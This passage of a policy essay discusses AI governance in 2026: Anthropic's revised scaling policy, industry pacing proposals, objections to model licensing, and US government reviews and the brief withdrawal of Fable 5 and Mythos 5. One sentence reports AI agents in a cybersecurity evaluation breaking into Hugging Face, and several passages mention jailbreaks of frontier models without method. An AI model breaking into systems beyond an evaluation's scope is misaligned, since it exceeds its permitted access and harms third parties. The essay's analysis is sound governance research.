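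The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections remain part of Anthropic's own plans. At higher capability levels, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the model weights. That level of security is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's official reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky thought the next level of security would have required a pause that might last years, and he expected some rivals to see a pause as an opportunity.

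His second reason is what he calls the "grey zone", in which a developer can't show that its model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position since May 2025, and he expects developers to remain there for a long time. A company that stopped work then would seriously harm itself and might persuade nobody. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to win support for global action.

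The old policy also put pressure on the people assessing risk, because Anthropic might have had to stop developing AI if they concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

Making the commitment compulsory would not solve all of these problems. A law that covered every serious competitor would deal with the first, at least within one country. But legislators would face the same grey zone when deciding how much evidence should trigger a costly delay. And if developers still did the testing, a legal penalty for finding danger could increase the pressure on their assessors, which is a good reason to have someone else do the tests.

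Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and Risk Reports on its models every three to six months. Karnofsky argues that people work harder towards an ambitious goal they can reach than towards a requirement they consider impossible. There is some early support for this, though it comes from a goal that Anthropic both set and judged itself. The company had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October 2026.

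Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They are also glad that Risk Reports can cover models used only inside the company.

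Some critics accused Anthropic of making its promise sound more binding than it was. The history of the escape clause lends their criticism some support. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures. The promise had always been conditional, but the condition was in a footnote and became much easier to meet. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misleading impression.

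Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that's appropriate, and version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, still doesn't commit Anthropic to following its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

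### Slowing down together

If companies won't stop alone, they need a way to slow down together. Anthropic raised this possibility on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The company said this had not yet happened, but that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase as of May. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that safety research and social institutions could keep up.

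The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) compared this with the failed 2023 call for a pause. It pointed out that three years later humanity had survived and US unemployment was only 4.3 percent. Those are fair points against earlier predictions, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if AI automated its own development.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their argument, which resembles the one behind RSP version 3, was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself.

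In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers should slow the improvement of their models. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought researchers could learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with government support, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

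By the end of November, Anthropic had begun to slow down on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

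The waiting period is a kind of if-then commitment with a simpler trigger. It applies when a model is more advanced than earlier ones, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. The developer then has to wait a fixed time, rather than put in place a protection that may not exist yet. This avoids much of the grey zone, but someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier, and two weeks may not be enough to find a serious problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

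The six-week delay also complicates the argument that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic accepted it. But Anthropic chose the timing, and no tripwire required the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still describes a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

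## Who decides: democratic objections and the US model reviews of 2026

Much of the opposition to faster AI rules is about who should decide. Many critics hold that the rules must come from open, accountable procedures that people can challenge. These critics have no organisation or common name, but they can be called "democratic-process advocates".

They overlap with the AI safety researchers. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about technology, co-authored the 2023 paper. Its acknowledgements list both Karnofsky and Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who became one of the paper's sharpest critics.

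### Licensing and the concentration of power

Howard's critique, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), began as a "red-team" review of the paper, a deliberate search for its weaknesses. He starts from the fact that a foundation model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can build one that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who wants to guarantee safety must therefore deny people access to the model itself and let them use only a narrow service that the developer controls, such as ChatGPT.

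The developer's staff keep full access, so they can study and change the weights, adapt the model to new tasks and use it to build the next one, which increases their lead. If AI becomes extremely powerful, other companies, governments and criminals will all want the same access. Some will pay to train their own model, at a cost Howard put at about $100 million. Others will steal the weights, or seek jobs in the companies and agencies that control them. Licensing widens the gap because newcomers need permission to compete. Howard thinks the "undemocratic licensing board" that would decide who may build the technology could become the most powerful group in the world.

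He concedes that if AI turns out to be less powerful, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture. So the objection is strongest in the case licensing is meant for.

Howard would regulate risky uses and hold people liable for the harm they do with a model. He would also require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure the infrastructure itself. Securing every benchtop DNA printer that could help make a pathogen, for example, would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. He would support open-source models so that many more people could look for threats and build defences.

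Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this. They want safeguards against capture and a role for academics and consumer representatives, which would make a licensing board less closed, though still unelected. Their better reply is that a legislature can repeal a bad licensing law, while a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, as Khawam (2026) also notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Howard answers that bad regulation can be just as permanent because the people who profit from it will defend it, which is a real danger, although repeal is at least possible.

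Some of Howard's other premises look weaker now. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Howard could reply that running a test is a use, but rules written for hospitals or banks that use AI wouldn't have covered this test. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that gave transformative artificial general intelligence less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043, a confidence that few people who have followed AI over the past three years would share.

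He was right, however, that controlling access would be hard. Advanced open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen now come from China, so an American board would not have the final say he feared, and it would also have less power to prevent misuse.

### Speed and public procedure

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before a US regulator could block dangerous models without losing in court. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 when it rejected a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

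Even with a new law, the agency would be slow. Besides notice and comment and White House review, it would face the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires approval before an agency asks ten or more people identical questions. By Mark and Scher's figures, the preparatory steps can take 208 days and the White House budget office's review another 60. The agency might have to repeat this process whenever it changed its safety requirements. In the September 2025 version of their paper, they write that Congress must make exceptions to all of these procedures for model regulators.

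Notice and comment causes delay, but it also lets people with no connection to the agency or the industry point out errors in a draft. An AI regulator would need that check more than most agencies, because its tests would be new and the companies would supply much of its information. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers instead of models, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the public's impulses. On that view, some of the delay is healthy.

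An exemption could leave other checks in place. Mark and Scher's regulator would still have to support its criteria with evidence and apply them consistently, since courts can set aside arbitrary decisions. Congress could also let the agency issue a rule immediately and take comments afterwards, with the rule expiring unless the agency confirms it. Comments have less influence on a rule already in force, but the agency could still use them to correct the next version.

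The executive branch already has more freedom where national security is involved. The usual requirement to seek public comment doesn't apply to rules about military or foreign affairs functions.

### Vague terms and political abuse

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel warned that AI safety advocates were about to hand governments a dangerous tool. His Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, responded to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other military contractors.

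Patel argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" can mean whatever a government wants. Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs are a mistake, or treat a model's refusal to help with surveillance as a security threat. He points out that the government had already stretched laws that have nothing to do with AI. The supply-chain power, from a 2018 defence bill, was meant to keep parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of American military hardware. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law.

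This evidence partly counts against his conclusion. Officials could pressure Anthropic without any AI statute, so the lack of one didn't protect the company. Still, a regulator with power over models would give them another, more direct tool.

A legislature can make the terms narrower. Karnofsky's weapons tripwire, for example, is specific enough that it would be very hard to apply to a chatbot's opinion on tariffs. American courts also distrust licensing laws that affect speech and let officials refuse a license for any reason. Mark and Scher explain that courts treat such laws as *prior restraints* (restrictions on speech before it happens) and require procedural safeguards. Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat model weights as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either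 way.

Patel accepts that some regulation may be inevitable and that it could help companies coordinate on safety. He prefers bans on specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and separate laws against government abuse of AI. He admits that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a would-be despot couldn't exploit.

### Companies that set their own triggers

Companies set the triggers if the government doesn't. California and New York let each developer choose the capabilities that require protection, and Anthropic was able to narrow its own security standard just as the standard came into force. Voters can't remove the people who make these choices. Howard quotes Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who thinks Congress would laugh at the head of JPMorgan if he said that finance is too complicated for lawmakers and that banks should therefore decide for themselves how to prevent money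 laundering.

Wiblin has said for years that frontier AI is too dangerous to leave entirely to private companies, yet he opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. He sees no contradiction, since someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object if the chief demands bribes to open them. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, even an OpenAI executive told Politico that no lab should decide on its own how to evaluate advanced systems.

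A statute can grant a power, limit it and make it expire, and a later legislature can take it away. Voters have no such control over a safety framework that a company writes for itself. But control through statute depends on the legislature paying attention.

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. The result doesn't show which scheme they would support, because people who gave the same answer might want licences, outright bans or something else.

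### The executive order of June 2026

The US government began its own reviews of frontier models in 2026 without a new statute. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability.

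Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, then help officials choose "trusted partners" who would receive it early. The stated aim was to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order says explicitly that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that nobody can use it to enforce rights against the government in court.

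Just Security criticised the order before most of its consequences were visible. The 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long early access can last, and AI developers are the only outside group it involves in designing the framework. Just Security was concerned that the White House and a few leading companies would jointly control the market, outside normal rulemaking procedures.

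### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter under export-control law. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the government's step unprecedented.

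An administration official told Axios that the government blocked foreign access because another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos and officials had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the government worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse advanced models.

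Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

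Anthropic had an incentive to play down the danger, and the government may have known things it couldn't publish. But teiss reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Export-control specialists also questioned the legal basis, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations don't control remote access.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers began to regain access the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), a standard at least as vague as the ones Patel objected to.

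### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and Altman called it "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

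Critics disagree about what kind of abuse to fear. Just Security expected a comfortable partnership between the White House and the largest companies, while the Center for American Progress describes coercion. The events of June fit coercion better, since the government took a leading developer's best product off the market. The Center also suspects a political motive because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. But officials restricted OpenAI's model as well, which suggests they had a real security concern, even if they treated Anthropic more harshly.

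The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. The framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In October, Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces are not independent. By early November the administration was still refusing to release information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

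Conner imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. He has no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had, as long as the rules are secret.

### Comparison with the 2023 design

Like licensing, the reviews may require a developer to wait for the government before releasing a model widely. They differ in most other ways from what Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

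| | 2023 proposal | US reviews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A regulator with powers set by law | An executive order and existing export controls |
| Standards | Developed with standards bodies and revised over time | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| Who decides | An expert regulator, not named | The NSA designates models; the Commerce Department ordered the withdrawal |
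| Consultation | Researchers, ethics experts and consumer representatives | AI developers |
| Appeal | Left for others to design | No enforceable rights under the order; Anthropic negotiated |

The NSA has expertise in hacking, and some of its tests probably have to stay secret so that attackers can't learn from them. That is a good reason to classify test questions, but a weaker reason to hide which models the framework covers or how a company can challenge a decision.

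The executive branch took two models offline within days of a launch and allowed them back in less than three weeks, far less time than ordinary rulemaking takes. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the withdrawal prevented any harm, because the government did not publish its evidence or its standard. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an arbitrary-looking regime encourages companies to game it or comply selectively.

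This is weak evidence about how licensing under a statute would work. If the statute required published standards, Anthropic would have known before the launch what counted as an unacceptable jailbreak, and it could have challenged a refusal in court. A licensing regulator might still be slow or rely too heavily on the companies it oversees. It might also face pressure from the same president, so the statute would need to protect its independence.

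Several critics of the June action still want the government to be able to block a model. Anthropic supports such a power under a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It calls two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address some of these problems.
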